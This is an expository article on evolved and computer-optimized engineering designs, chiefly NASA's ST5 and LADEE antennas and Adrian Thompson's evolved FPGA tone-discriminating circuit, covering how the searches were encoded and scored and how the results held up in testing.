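# Evolved and computer-optimized engineering designs that experts found implausible

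## How does a search program arrive at a shape no engineer would draw?

Engineers normally design a new part by starting from an old one that works. Since the 1990s, some have instead specified what the part must do and had a computer program search for a shape that does it. Such programs have produced radio antennas, electronic circuits, load-bearing brackets and chip layouts, and some of the results look wrong. The antenna that NASA flew on its ST5 satellites in 2006 is a short wire bent at seemingly random angles. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that distinguishes two tones, but at first he could only guess how it worked. Topology optimization, which computes where to place material in a given space, tends to produce structural parts that look like bone.

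Engineers have doubted designs like these, sometimes with reason. Some of the designs worked when people built them, but others depended on a software error or a quirk of one piece of hardware. The same simple procedure can produce both kinds. It needs a set of allowed designs, a way to score any of them, and a rule for using the scores so far to choose the next candidates. The program keeps scoring candidates and choosing new ones until the score stops improving or the computer time runs out.

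### A toy example: breeding a bent wire

An evolutionary algorithm varies a population of candidate designs, keeps the better-scoring ones and repeats. The genetic algorithm, a common variety, stores each design as a string of symbols, loosely like a chromosome. The example that follows uses an invented problem and invented numbers.

A wire rises from a short stem on a metal plate. It has to send out a usable signal at three angles: near the horizon, halfway up and overhead. It consists of three straight pieces of equal length, joined end to end, and each piece can point in one of four directions. An encoding translates between bits and shapes, with two bits for each piece's direction: 00 means straight up, 01 a slant to the left, 10 a slant to the right and 11 flat to the right. Six bits therefore describe a whole wire, and the design space holds 64 wires.

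The program then scores each wire. A simulator, software that predicts a design's behaviour from a simplified model of the physics, gives the wire a signal strength from 0 to 10 at each angle. A formula called the fitness function turns these strengths into the score that the search improves. In this example, the score is the weakest of the three signals, so a wire with a very strong signal overhead but none at the horizon scores 0.

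| Generation | Wire | Code | Pieces, from the stem outward | Signal at horizon, halfway, overhead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | A | 00 01 00 | up, slant left, up | 8, 5, 1 | 1 |
| Random start | B | 00 10 11 | up, slant right, flat | 3, 6, 4 | 3 |
| Random start | C | 11 00 01 | flat, up, slant left | 5, 2, 7 | 2 |
| Random start | D | 11 11 10 | flat, flat, slant right | 0, 3, 9 | 0 |
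| First | E | 00 10 01 | up, slant right, slant left | 6, 5, 7 | 5 |
| First | F | 01 00 11 | slant left, up, flat | 4, 7, 4 | 4 |
| Second | G | 00 00 11 | up, up, flat | 7, 6, 4 | 4 |
| Second | H | 01 10 11 | slant left, slant right, flat | 6, 7, 6 | 6 |

Selection removes A and D and keeps B and C as parents. Crossover cuts both parents' codes at the same place, here after the fourth bit, and swaps the ends. Joining B's first two pieces to C's last piece makes wire E, and joining C's first two to B's last makes 11 00 11. Mutation then flips a random bit, here the first bit of 11 00 11, which turns it into F.

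E and F now have the best scores, so they breed. This time the cut falls after the second bit. One child, G, is an upright wire with a flat arm, a shape any antenna engineer would recognise. The other child is 01 10 01 until a mutation flips its fifth bit, producing H, which leans left, then right, then runs flat. Nobody drew H, but it has the best score. The fitness function has no term for straightness or symmetry, so H loses no points for being crooked.

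With only 64 possible wires, a program could score every one, but real problems have too many possible shapes for that. *Process for the design of antennas using genetic algorithms*, a patent Altshuler and Linden filed in 1995 for the US Air Force, describes a seven-piece wire in which each piece could end at any of 32,768 points. That takes fifteen bits a piece and allows 2^105 shapes, about 4 × 10^31. They confined the wire to a cube half a wavelength on a side and sought a circularly polarised signal (one whose electric field rotates as it travels) at 1600 megahertz in every direction from 10 degrees above the horizon upward. They tried five, six, seven and eight pieces, and seven did best, with six close behind. They built both, and the measurements agreed well with the computation, even though the wires were bent rather crudely and the computation was for an infinite metal plate.

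### Searching by gradient

An evolutionary algorithm uses only the scores. Gradient-based search also computes how each small change to the design would alter the score, then adjusts every variable slightly to improve it. Done naively, this requires an extra simulation for every variable at every step. The adjoint method needs only two simulations per step, however many variables there are. One simulates the device working normally, and the other drives it backwards from the desired output. *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* (2026) puts a typical run at several hundred steps. *Compact 200 line MATLAB code for inverse design in photonics* (2020) compares the two approaches on one flat-lens problem. A genetic algorithm took 27,600 evaluations, while the gradient method took 208 and produced a better lens. In *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization*,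 Sigmund (2011) reran a small beam problem that other researchers had solved by an evolutionary method in 15,730 evaluations. He needed 60, and his beam was very slightly stiffer. Sigmund was writing a polemic, but he granted that a search without gradients works with any analysis software that returns a number. Gradient-based search also leads to the nearest good design, so the answer can depend on the starting point, as *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) notes.

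Evolutionary and non-evolutionary methods both produce strange shapes, so the strangeness can't come from mutation and selection. It has more to do with which shapes the encoding and the score allow, and how many of those people normally ignore.

### Why people design differently

Engineers ignore most possible designs for good reasons. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) describes the usual human method as divide and conquer. A designer splits a system into modules and keeps the interactions between them few, so that each module can be worked on separately without upsetting the rest. Abstract models bring further rules. A digital designer treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Real transistors pass through every voltage in between, so the designer keeps the model accurate by adding a clock that makes each part of the circuit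 wait until its neighbours have settled. A circuit might do the same job without a clock, but the designer could not easily predict that it would.

Antenna designers have similar habits. According to Altshuler and Linden, an engineer who needs circular polarisation picks a type of antenna known to provide it, such as a helix, and then tunes its length, diameter, pitch and number of turns. *Wiring like mother nature* (Linden and Altshuler, 1999) adds that designers usually keep structures simple, and often symmetric, so that they can understand them, although simulators can handle far more complicated ones.

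A search program can select designs by how well they perform, without analyzing how they work. In a simulation, Thompson and colleagues used one to evolve a circuit from 100 logic gates, each of which took a few billionths of a second to respond. The goal was an output that switched on and off a thousand times a second, without a clock or slow components. The program bred populations of 30 circuits, giving the best-ranked circuit twenty times the breeding weight of the lowest-ranked one it kept. After 40 generations, the best circuit ran at about 4 kilohertz instead of the target 1 kilohertz. This was some 4,500 times slower than the best of the initial random circuits, and the score was still rising when the researchers stopped for lack of computer time. The circuit worked by beating, in which trains of pulses at slightly different frequencies combine into a much slower rhythm. The beating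 involved the whole network of 68 connected gates, and a program that looked for separate modules in it found none.

Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesize in *Explorations in design space* that conventional methods work within constrained regions of the space of possible circuits and never consider most of it. That seems right, although most of the circuits in the neglected regions are presumably useless.

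The search is also limited by how designs are encoded and scored, but not by anyone's need to follow the reasoning. In *The Significance of Genetic Representation in Genetic Antenna Design* (2003), O'Donnell, Altshuler and Best encoded the same small-antenna problem in three ways. An encoding that listed the corner points of a few straight pieces could not produce smooth curves. One that listed the turn from each short piece to the next could, and the best antenna had a standing wave ratio (a measure of how much power bounces back from the antenna) about a third lower. These results came from simulations, and the team had not yet confirmed them by measurement.

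Experts easily overlook gaps in the score because they fill them in without thinking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of researchers' first-hand anecdotes, describes an evolved lens system that met the formal specification and beat earlier solutions by a factor of two. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which no optical designer would have thought to forbid.

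### Scoring in a simulator and scoring on hardware

Most searches score their candidates in a simulator, because building thousands of antennas would be impractical. The alternative is intrinsic evaluation, in which the program scores each candidate by running it on real hardware. This is practical with hardware such as a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and wiring are set by configuration bits that a computer can rewrite in moments. Some experiments combine simulation with real hardware. Thompson and colleagues evolved a robot's controller on a real circuit that drove real motors, but the wheels spun in the air while a computer calculated where the robot would have gone and supplied the matching sonar echoes. After 35 generations, the robot avoided the walls of a real room as well as those in the simulation.

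Either way, the search improves a design's performance where the program scores it. The reality gap, a term from robotics, is the difference between that performance and the design's performance in use. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with no random noise, realistic noise or double that, and then loaded them onto the real robot. Behaviour carried over best when the simulated noise was realistic. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) reports that the best simulated gait's score differed by more than 100 per cent when the gait was moved to a real four-legged robot. For gaits from a search that also favoured behaviour the simulator could predict well, the difference was under 10 per cent.

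Intrinsic evaluation removes the simulator's errors but doesn't close the gap, because a search can rely on a chip's accidental properties as readily as on any others. A similar problem had appeared earlier in the simulated oscillator. Each gate had its own randomly chosen delay, fixed for the whole run, and when the researchers drew new delays, the evolved circuit did no better than a random one. They expected the same difficulty with real chips, and it later arose with Thompson's tone circuit.

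### Three ways to defy intuition

People call a design counter-intuitive for different reasons, and the reason affects how much the doubt should count.

Sometimes only the shape is unfamiliar. A topology-optimized bracket may look unlike anything in a parts catalogue and still carry its load by ordinary tension and compression. Its odd shape is weak evidence of anything, and a load test can show whether it holds.

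In other cases nobody understands how the design works. Altshuler and Linden called the theory of operation of their crooked wire antenna "a very difficult problem to solve". Their simulator contained all the laws of electromagnetism, but they had no short explanation of why these bends produce that radiation pattern. A design can work well without such an explanation, but its users then have little idea how it will behave under conditions nobody has tested. This is a more serious concern than an odd shape, and more so for Thompson's circuit than for a copper wire.

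A search can also find designs that perform better than informed people thought possible. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for the fastest gait of a simulated six-legged robot, repeated for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that a robot has to walk on its feet, so they expected no gait to exist for the case where all six feet touched the ground 0 per cent of the time. The search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. A result like this should be checked for errors in the simulator and the score before it is accepted, but this gait was legitimate.

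Doubting that evolution can design anything is also different from doubting a particular design. Lehman and colleagues report that in the 1990s, professional designers told the computer scientist Peter Bentley that evolution could not invent even a table. His program later produced several, including ordinary four-legged ones, and someone built one that stayed in use for nearly two decades. The tables themselves were not counter-intuitive. Bentley also co-wrote the collection that reports the designers' remark, which was published some twenty years later, so the report is weaker evidence of what engineers believed than a record from the time would be.

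### What people still choose

Altshuler and Linden wrote that they gave the computer free rein, and that no human antenna designer would have arrived at their wire by analysis. The claim about human designers is plausible, although patent applicants have every reason to stress how unobvious their invention is. But the program chose only the bends in the wire. The two men had already settled on thin straight wires in series, the size of the cube and the number of pieces. They had also decided what counted as a good signal and accepted a model with an infinite metal plate.

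Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who evolved the ST5 antenna, write that the engineer picks the search technique, its settings and the basic form of the antenna, and the algorithm then looks for the best configuration within those bounds. The team had trouble making branched antennas precisely enough, so it limited later searches to wires without branches. The team also wrote the fitness function. Because different runs can produce different designs, it ran the search many times and then chose which antenna to build.

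## What did NASA's evolved antenna have to do, and did it do it?

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, or ST5, tested new equipment on three small satellites, each about 25 kilograms and half a metre across. Each satellite had two antennas, one on its top deck and one on its bottom deck, for exchanging commands and data with the ground. The mission's managers hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design the antennas by conventional methods. A group led by Jason Lohn at NASA's Ames Research Center worked on the same problem with evolutionary algorithms. The two teams worked separately, so ST5 is a rare case with both a human design and an evolved one for the same job.

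### The specification

The original plan put the satellites in an elongated orbit that reached about 35,000 kilometres above the Earth, where they would communicate with a dish 34 metres wide. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the requirements for that orbit. The antenna had to transmit at 8470 megahertz and receive at 7209 megahertz. It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 centimetres (six inches) in height and diameter.

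The main requirement concerned gain, which compares an antenna's signal in one direction with the signal from an imaginary antenna that spreads the same power equally in every direction. Engineers express gain in decibels, written dBic when the signal is circularly polarised. At 0 dBic the two signals are equal, at 3 dBic the real antenna's is about twice as strong, and at −5 dBic it is about a third as strong. ST5 needed at least 0 dBic at all angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, in every direction around it. The axis points straight out from the deck, so 0 degrees is overhead and 90 degrees is level with the deck.

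ST5 also required a low standing wave ratio, which is 1 when no power bounces back from the antenna. The ratio had to be less than 1.2 at the transmit frequency, meaning that under 1 per cent of the power bounces back, and less than 1.5 at the receive frequency, meaning under 4 per cent. Although none of these numbers is remarkable alone, the difficulty was getting circular polarisation over such a wide range of angles at two frequencies some 16 per cent apart.

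NASA also specified a preferred pattern, with gain rising from 0 dBic at 40 degrees to 2 dBic at 80 degrees and 4 dBic at 90 degrees, because of how the satellites would be oriented relative to the Earth. The managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to this pattern than to the formal requirement, and the contractor designed one. It was a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound around a common axis. Lohn and colleagues report that it did not strictly meet the formal requirement, but that it performed well and the managers found it acceptable.

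### Two programs for bending wire

Derek Linden, a member of the Ames team, had evolved crooked wire antennas with Edward Altshuler in the 1990s. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) cites several of these earlier projects, including a 1996 article on automating the design of wire antennas, Linden's 1997 doctoral thesis at MIT, a 1997 antenna meant to cover the whole sky above it, and a 2000 paper on evolving wires with a satellite's structure around them. From this experience, the team chose the basic form of the ST5 antenna before running any program. It would have four identical wire arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. The programs had to design only one arm, which the software copied to make the other three.

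One program stored an arm as a list of coordinates for the points where the wire bends, so an arm with four straight pieces took twelve numbers. In each generation, the program kept the better half of a population of 50 arms and bred replacements for the rest, occasionally shifting a coordinate by a small random amount. Its fitness function measured only gain. At both frequencies, it added the square of the shortfall for every direction in the required range where gain fell below 3 dBic.

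The other program allowed the arms to branch. It stored each arm as a set of drawing instructions, like those that steer the "turtle" in the programming language Logo. One instruction adds a straight wire of a given length and thickness, and the others turn the drawing direction around one of three axes. Where the instructions split into two sequences, the wire splits too. The best antenna's evolved code had runs of up to a dozen turns where two would have been enough.

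The branching program used a more elaborate score, which it tried to make as small as possible:

F = VSWR × gain × outlier

VSWR stands for voltage standing wave ratio. This term multiplies the ratios at the two frequencies after adjusting them. An antenna got no credit for going below 1.1, and any increase above 1.15 at the transmit frequency or 1.25 at the receive frequency counted three times. An antenna exactly at the mission's limits of 1.2 and 1.5 therefore got 1.3 × 2.0 = 2.6, while the best possible value was 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

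For the gain term, the program checked about 800 directions, spaced 5 degrees apart, from 40 to 90 degrees off the axis and all the way around it. It added up every shortfall below 0.5 dBic, divided the total by 10 and added 1. The outlier term started at 1 and grew by 0.1 for every direction with a gain below about 0 dBic, no matter how far below.

An antenna with ideal standing wave ratios but a gain of −0.5 dBic in ten directions would fall 1 decibel short of the target in each of them. Its gain and outlier terms would both be 2, so its score would be 1.21 × 2 × 2 = 4.84, four times the best possible score.

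### Allowing for errors in the model

The team calculated every candidate's performance with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, a standard antenna simulator. A satellite half a metre wide is 13 to 15 wavelengths across at these frequencies, and simulating all of it for every candidate would have taken too long, so the program treated the deck as an infinite metal plate during the search. The team later simulated the finished designs on a plate with the shape and size of the satellite's deck. NASA's public statement that the software designs an antenna as if it were bolted to the spacecraft describes this later check on ST5 better than it describes the search.

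People also can't bend wire exactly as a computer specifies. The branching program allowed for this by scoring every antenna several times, each time with small random changes to its joint angles and wire thickness, and keeping the worst score, so an antenna that worked only with perfect bends would do badly. Lohn and colleagues found that antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies, which they had not asked for.

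The targets also included a margin. The mission needed 0 dBic, but the branching program aimed for 0.5 and the coordinate program aimed for 3. The simulator could therefore overestimate the gain somewhat and the real antenna would still meet the requirement. These precautions took little effort, and nobody had to know in advance which part of the model was wrong.

### The first antennas and the change of orbit

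The team built the best antenna from each program. It did not try to find out which program was better, since it wanted a usable antenna and had not run them enough times for a statistical comparison. According to a NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews, the initial design took about ten hours on a network of personal computers.

The antenna from the branching program, ST5-3-10, was measured at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves so that reflections don't distort the results. Its gain pattern met the requirement. Its standing wave ratio was slightly too high, which Lohn and colleagues attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment. They predicted that the antenna would comply once the mismatch was corrected. They still described it as fully compliant, although for the standing wave ratio that claim rested partly on their prediction. They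 also admitted that the branched antenna was slightly difficult to make without automatic bending and soldering machines.

ST5-3-10 then began qualification tests, which hardware must pass at or beyond expected service conditions before use. The antenna never flew, because the mission changed. Webb, Carlisle and Slavin explain in *The New Millennium Program Space Technology 5 (ST-5) Mission* that ST5 was supposed to share a large rocket with another payload, but no suitable ride was available. In early 2004 NASA instead planned a separate launch on a small Pegasus rocket, which would put the satellites in a polar orbit between 300 and 4,500 kilometres up, far lower than originally planned.

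In the new orbit, the antenna also needed some signal near its axis, at least −5 dBic between 0 and 40 degrees. The requirement was lenient, but Linden and colleagues explain that no four-armed antenna of this kind could meet it, because its symmetry leaves no signal directly overhead. Each arm has an identical twin half a turn away. The sideways currents in the twins always flow in opposite directions, so their signals cancel, and currents that run up and down the axis send nothing along it. More generations would not have helped, since every bend in one arm appeared in the other three as well. The designers had chosen this symmetry and had to remove it themselves.

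The team switched to a single arm without branches and changed the score. The new gain term set a target of 2 dBic from overhead out to 80 degrees and −3 dBic beyond that. Shortfalls counted three times as much when the gain fell below a lower floor. Angles from 40 to 80 degrees still carried the most weight, roughly ten times that of angles nearer the axis.

A new smoothness term replaced the outlier term. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the signal from an antenna stronger on one side would have risen and fallen with each turn. The smoothness term used the standard deviation of the gain around the antenna at each angle, so a more uneven pattern got a worse score.

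Within about four weeks of the change, the team had modified its software, evolved a new antenna called ST5-33-142-7 and built a prototype. Measurements in the Goddard chamber confirmed that it met the new requirements. This time, according to NASA's *Evolved Antenna*, the algorithm ran for days on a supercomputer.

The speed of the redesign seems to be the strongest practical argument for using evolution here. The search needed little change because most of the new mission's requirements could go into the fitness function. In *Space Technology 5*, Carlisle and Webb also considered the quick, inexpensive redesign the antenna's most significant advantage. They were the mission's deputy project manager and systems engineer, and were not on the team that evolved the antenna.

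### What flew, and how well it worked

The three satellites launched on 22 March 2006 and operated until 30 June. Each had two antennas, the evolved ST5-33-142-7 facing north and the contractor's quadrifilar helix facing south. The mission used the evolved antennas extensively, and Carlisle and Webb report that they "performed very well". NASA's *Enabling Technologies* reports that they "Operated well within specification."

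These are short verdicts without any gain measurements from orbit. But Carlisle and Webb also reported faults in other equipment on the same satellites, which makes their praise for the antenna more believable. The sun sensor produced false pulses that the team had to work around, and the experimental heat-control coatings also had problems. Still, a working radio link is a less demanding test than a measured radiation pattern, and the antenna could have lost a little gain in some directions without anyone noticing.

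The most impressive results come from ground tests, in which Linden and colleagues mounted pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite because a satellite's two antennas work together. Two helices reached 38 per cent efficiency, and a helix with an evolved antenna reached 80 per cent. Two evolved antennas reached 93 per cent, but that arrangement never flew. Each satellite carried one antenna of each type, so the relevant comparison is between 38 and 80 per cent.

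Even the 80 per cent figure may not describe the exact design that flew, because the published plot of a mixed pair shows an evolved antenna with a different number, ST5-104-33. The figure is also too high to be a simple average of 38 and 93 per cent, and the paper does not explain how the team calculated it.

The large difference arose because the helix needed a matching network, a small circuit that adapts an antenna to its cable, and such circuits lose power. Webb and colleagues attribute the evolved antenna's efficiency, which they put at over 90 per cent, to having no such circuit. The evolved antenna looked more complicated than the helix but was simpler to assemble. Its wire was soldered directly to the connector and stood on a plain aluminium plate, while the helix sat on a printed circuit board with extra components.

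### Did it beat the human design?

The people who evolved the antenna have given different answers. In 2003, they wrote that the contractor's helix missed the formal gain requirement but performed well and satisfied the managers. In 2004, Lohn, Hornby and Linden submitted their antenna for an award recognizing evolved designs that compete with human ones. They argued that the contractor's antenna "did not meet the mission requirements" and theirs did, without mentioning that the managers had accepted the helix. The abstract in the same entry described the two antennas as comparable in performance.

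Lohn and colleagues used the word "comparable" again in 2008. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011), Hornby, Lohn and Linden wrote that the same first pair of evolved antennas had "outperformed" the contractor's.

"Comparable" is the fairest description of the first antennas, because the two teams aimed at different patterns and judging both antennas by either pattern would favor one of them. The contractor tuned the helix at the transmit frequency for high gain between about 75 and 90 degrees, to match the preferred pattern. ST5-3-10 had a fairly even gain of 2 to 4 decibels over a wider range of angles, and it met the formal requirement.

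The evolved antenna that flew has a better claim to be the winner. According to Carlisle and Webb, it had better coverage and much higher efficiency than the helix on the satellite's other deck, and it was easier to build reliably. However, the helix still had the beam shape its designers had chosen for the abandoned orbit. Only the evolved antenna had been redesigned for the mission, so the comparison doesn't show what the contractor could have done with the new requirements and another month.

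The comparison of labour has a similar weakness. Lohn and colleagues estimated that the first evolved prototype took three person-months to design and build, while the helix took five. But according to the 2004 announcement in SpaceNews, NASA scientists spent two years developing the software, and the three person-months presumably exclude most of that work. Leaving it out is reasonable if many later projects will use the software, just as nobody counts the years spent developing the contractor's design software. But the estimate would be misleading as the total labour behind one antenna.

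### How engineers reacted

In an article that NASA published before the launch, Lohn held up the four-armed version and said, "No human would build an antenna as crazy as this." Bruce Blevins, who worked at the laboratory that designed the helix, estimated in the same article that an experienced designer working full time would need 12 years to go through 100,000 designs, or roughly 30 every working day. Even then, he said, the designer might not find one as good. He added that he was very interested in learning the techniques.

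NASA wrote the article to promote the project, so it was unlikely to print a hostile comment. Still, Blevins had some reason to be defensive, and he later helped design evolved antennas for another NASA mission, which suggests that he meant what he said. Webb and colleagues describe the flown antenna as the product of a partnership between Ames, the company JEM Engineering and New Mexico State University.

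No documented objection to the ST5 antenna from a mission engineer has come to light. Before the launch, Webb and colleagues compared it to a small tree made from a bent paper clip, but praised its even gain and simple construction. The Ames team wrote that expert designers would probably not produce such a shape, which does not mean that experts thought it would fail.

The circumstances also made the antenna easy to accept. NASA had created ST5 to test new technology, so an unusual antenna suited the mission. The managers were satisfied with a conventional antenna, which they kept on the opposite deck. By the time they approved the evolved one, they also had chamber measurements, so an engineer who distrusted its shape could check its measured radiation pattern.

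### Later evolved antennas

While ST5 was flying, the same group was working on an antenna for TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite planned for the following decade. The specification required two types of antenna element, one that only received and one that also transmitted. The group used a crossed-element Yagi, a row of crossed metal rods along a central axis, and used the search to set the spacing and size of the crosses.

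About 150 evolutionary runs, followed by two rounds of hill climbing (repeatedly making small changes and keeping improvements), produced 23 finalists. Most came close to the specification, but only one exceeded it. Linden and colleagues analysed and tuned that design with a different, more accurate simulator, which was a stronger check than they had used for ST5. They then built the design, and the measurements largely agreed with the simulation. The single design could do the work of both types. The mission's managers still had to choose between it and a human design.

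Evolved antennas next went into space in 2013, on NASA's IRIS, a satellite that observes the Sun, and LADEE, a spacecraft that orbited the Moon to study its extremely thin atmosphere and dust. LADEE was a bolder use of the method than ST5 because all three of its antennas were evolved, so it had no conventional antenna to fall back on if they failed. Two low-gain antennas on opposite sides of the spacecraft covered nearly every direction, and a medium-gain antenna sent data faster in one direction.

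LADEE's engineers recorded a concern about the evolved antennas before the launch. Kuroda, Allard and colleagues (2014), in *Comm for Small Sats*, list the antennas among the risks the project had accepted, because they were "new designs without flight heritage". They list the spacecraft's new radio transponder, which was not evolved, for the same reason. The concern was therefore about novelty and would have applied to a new antenna of any shape. The team monitored the antennas throughout the mission, and the problems it was watching for did not occur.

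Tests early in the flight showed that the antennas' gain patterns had shifted slightly from those the model predicted. The shift had little effect because the radio link had plenty of signal to spare. Some of that surplus was not due to the antennas, because the engineers had planned for difficult conditions and an 18-metre ground dish, while the mission mostly used 34-metre dishes, which are more sensitive and more powerful.

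LADEE also had trouble with multipath, in which copies of a signal arrive by different routes and interfere with each other. This happened around the times when the Earth came into view or disappeared. Kuroda and colleagues had expected it, and they attribute part of it to the connection between the two low-gain antennas, which were always receiving together from opposite sides of the spacecraft. Two conventional antennas connected in the same way could have interfered too, so this is a drawback of the arrangement, and we can infer little from it about evolved shapes. The operators learned when to expect the effect and planned around it.

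In *Automated Synthesis of a Lunar Satellite Antenna System*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2015) report that the evolved antennas gave 65 per cent more downlink coverage than the conventional ones NASA had considered, and saved the mission 44 per cent in costs. Blevins was a co-author. These are the designers' own figures, and the conventional antennas never flew on LADEE. Lohn and colleagues also write that the evolved antennas performed above expectations during the flight, but the larger dishes and cautious planning that Kuroda and colleagues describe make it hard to know how much of this to credit to the antennas.

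In *Design of Antennas from Primitive Shapes Using Genetic Algorithms* (2024), Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues evolved antennas from up to seven connected blocks, cylinders, cones and spheres instead of bent wires. Their program compared each antenna's simulated radiation pattern with a target. It found designs that matched the target at a single frequency of 300 megahertz and over a band from 200 to 800 megahertz.

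The program worked with idealised antennas that were hollow and made of a perfect conductor. It also rejected any shape that electrically connected the two sides of the antenna's feed, because such a short circuit usually ruins an antenna. Rolla and colleagues acknowledge that this rule excludes some useful designs, including loops, and plan to replace it with a less restrictive one.

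## How did an evolved circuit tell two tones apart, and why did it falter on other chips?

The ST5 team searched for antennas in a simulator and measured the best ones afterwards. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) describes evolving his tone circuit entirely by intrinsic evaluation, which means testing candidates on a physical chip instead of in a simulator. The finished circuit depended on conditions nobody had specified, including the particular patch of silicon it ran on and the temperature of the laboratory.

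### A task for a hundred logic cells

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA not yet on sale, with 4,096 logic cells in a square grid. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could apply a simple logic function to signals from its four nearest neighbours and send on the result. It could also pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. The program could load random strings of bits without checking them first because none could damage the chip.

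The circuit had one input and one output. The input received a square wave, a voltage that jumps between high and low, at about 1 or 10 kilohertz. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson saw this as a first step towards recognising patterns, and suggested that a similar circuit could decode data sent down a telephone line.

Thompson's circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. A clock would have made the job easy, because a digital designer could count the ticks between one rise of the wave and the next and would find ten times as many for the slower tone. A capacitor charging through a resistor could also have provided the timing, because it takes a known time to charge.

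He writes that many people thought the task would be impossible under these conditions. He doesn't say who they were, but he published the remark soon after the experiment, and the circuit's speed suggests why they might have thought so. A signal took less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to pass through a cell, so it could pass through all 100 in turn within half a microsecond. The input stays high for 50 microseconds at 10 kilohertz and for 500 at 1 kilohertz, so the signal would have reached the end of the circuit when only 1 per cent of even the shorter pulse had passed. A ring of cells can keep a signal going round and act as a clock, but Thompson thought this would take far more than 100 cells, according to Davidson (1997) in *Creatures from Primordial Silicon*, a New Scientist article.

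The genetic algorithm began with 50 random strings of bits. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 more, flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. To test a string, the computer reset the chip, loaded the circuit and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, gave one reading for each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the fitness function was:

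score = | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so the circuit could output the high voltage for either tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1 per cent, but the search needed that small correction. Without it, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output received a small score, because the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two tones, and the search could not progress beyond such circuits.

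Thompson's earlier attempts failed because he recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 0 from a 1, so a very slightly better circuit scored no higher. Scoring circuits on their average output voltage let the search build on small improvements. The search determined the circuit's structure, but Thompson had to revise the scoring before the search could make progress.

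Testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations meant 250,000 tests. At about five seconds each, they add up to just over two weeks, and the whole run took two to three weeks. Thompson worked on a different project during that time.

### From a flat line to a clean signal

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed Thompson what the best circuit of each generation was doing.

| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
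|---|---|---|
| Random start | Steady 5 volts | Steady 5 volts |
| 220 | Rough copy of the input | Rough copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional dips | Rough copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts | Rough copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, irregular | Mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 volts, apart from rare spikes | Steady 5 volts, apart from rare spikes |
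| 4,100 | Steady 0 volts | Steady 5 volts |

The best random circuit's output did not depend on its input, and only measurement noise raised its score above zero. By generation 1,100 the circuit handled one tone almost perfectly. Later circuits behaved less tidily but separated the tones better, and before generation 2,800 the high and low outputs swapped. The last 1,000 generations brought no visible improvement.

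The 50 strings had also become very similar to one another before the scores began to climb. According to Thompson, this goes against the conventional view that genetic algorithms rely on a varied population to supply good parts to combine.

Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Each logic cell is a group of transistors that amplifies its input very strongly. The search didn't have to follow a digital designer's rules, so it could connect cells in loops where their voltages took any value and changed at any moment. Xilinx had made the chip for digital logic, but the evolving circuits used its cells as amplifiers.

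### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path to the output, which ruled out about half the wiring and cells. He then had a program clamp a randomly chosen cell, fixing its output at 0 or 1, and test the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another.

The program could not detect the effect of clamping some cells individually, though clamping several of them together made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson checked these cells by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes. He was left with 32 cells that he could not clamp without making the circuit worse.

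A few of the 32 cells had no path for their signals to reach the output, yet clamping them still affected the circuit. When Thompson clamped one in the top left corner, the output showed stray pulses or took slightly longer to change. Clamping another at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely. Two working connections passed through that cell, but its own output led nowhere. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs another nearby.

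The small number of cells is the main evidence that the circuit was efficient. Taubes, in the Discover article *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, reports Thompson's estimate that a human designer would need either 10 to 100 times as many cells or a clock. Thompson is more careful in his own paper, where he calls it reasonable to claim that the circuit uses much less silicon than a human design would, but adds that a genius might prove him wrong. He had no conventional circuit made under the same restrictions, so the comparison with human designers is much weaker than on ST5, where a contractor had built the rival antenna.

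### What heat, cold and a new position did

At its usual temperature of about 31 °C, the circuit told the two tones apart with plenty of margin. Its output was a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kilohertz and 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kilohertz. At frequencies in between, the output flickered between 0 and 5 volts, spending more time at 5 volts as the frequency rose. Nobody had tested frequencies other than the two original tones during the search.

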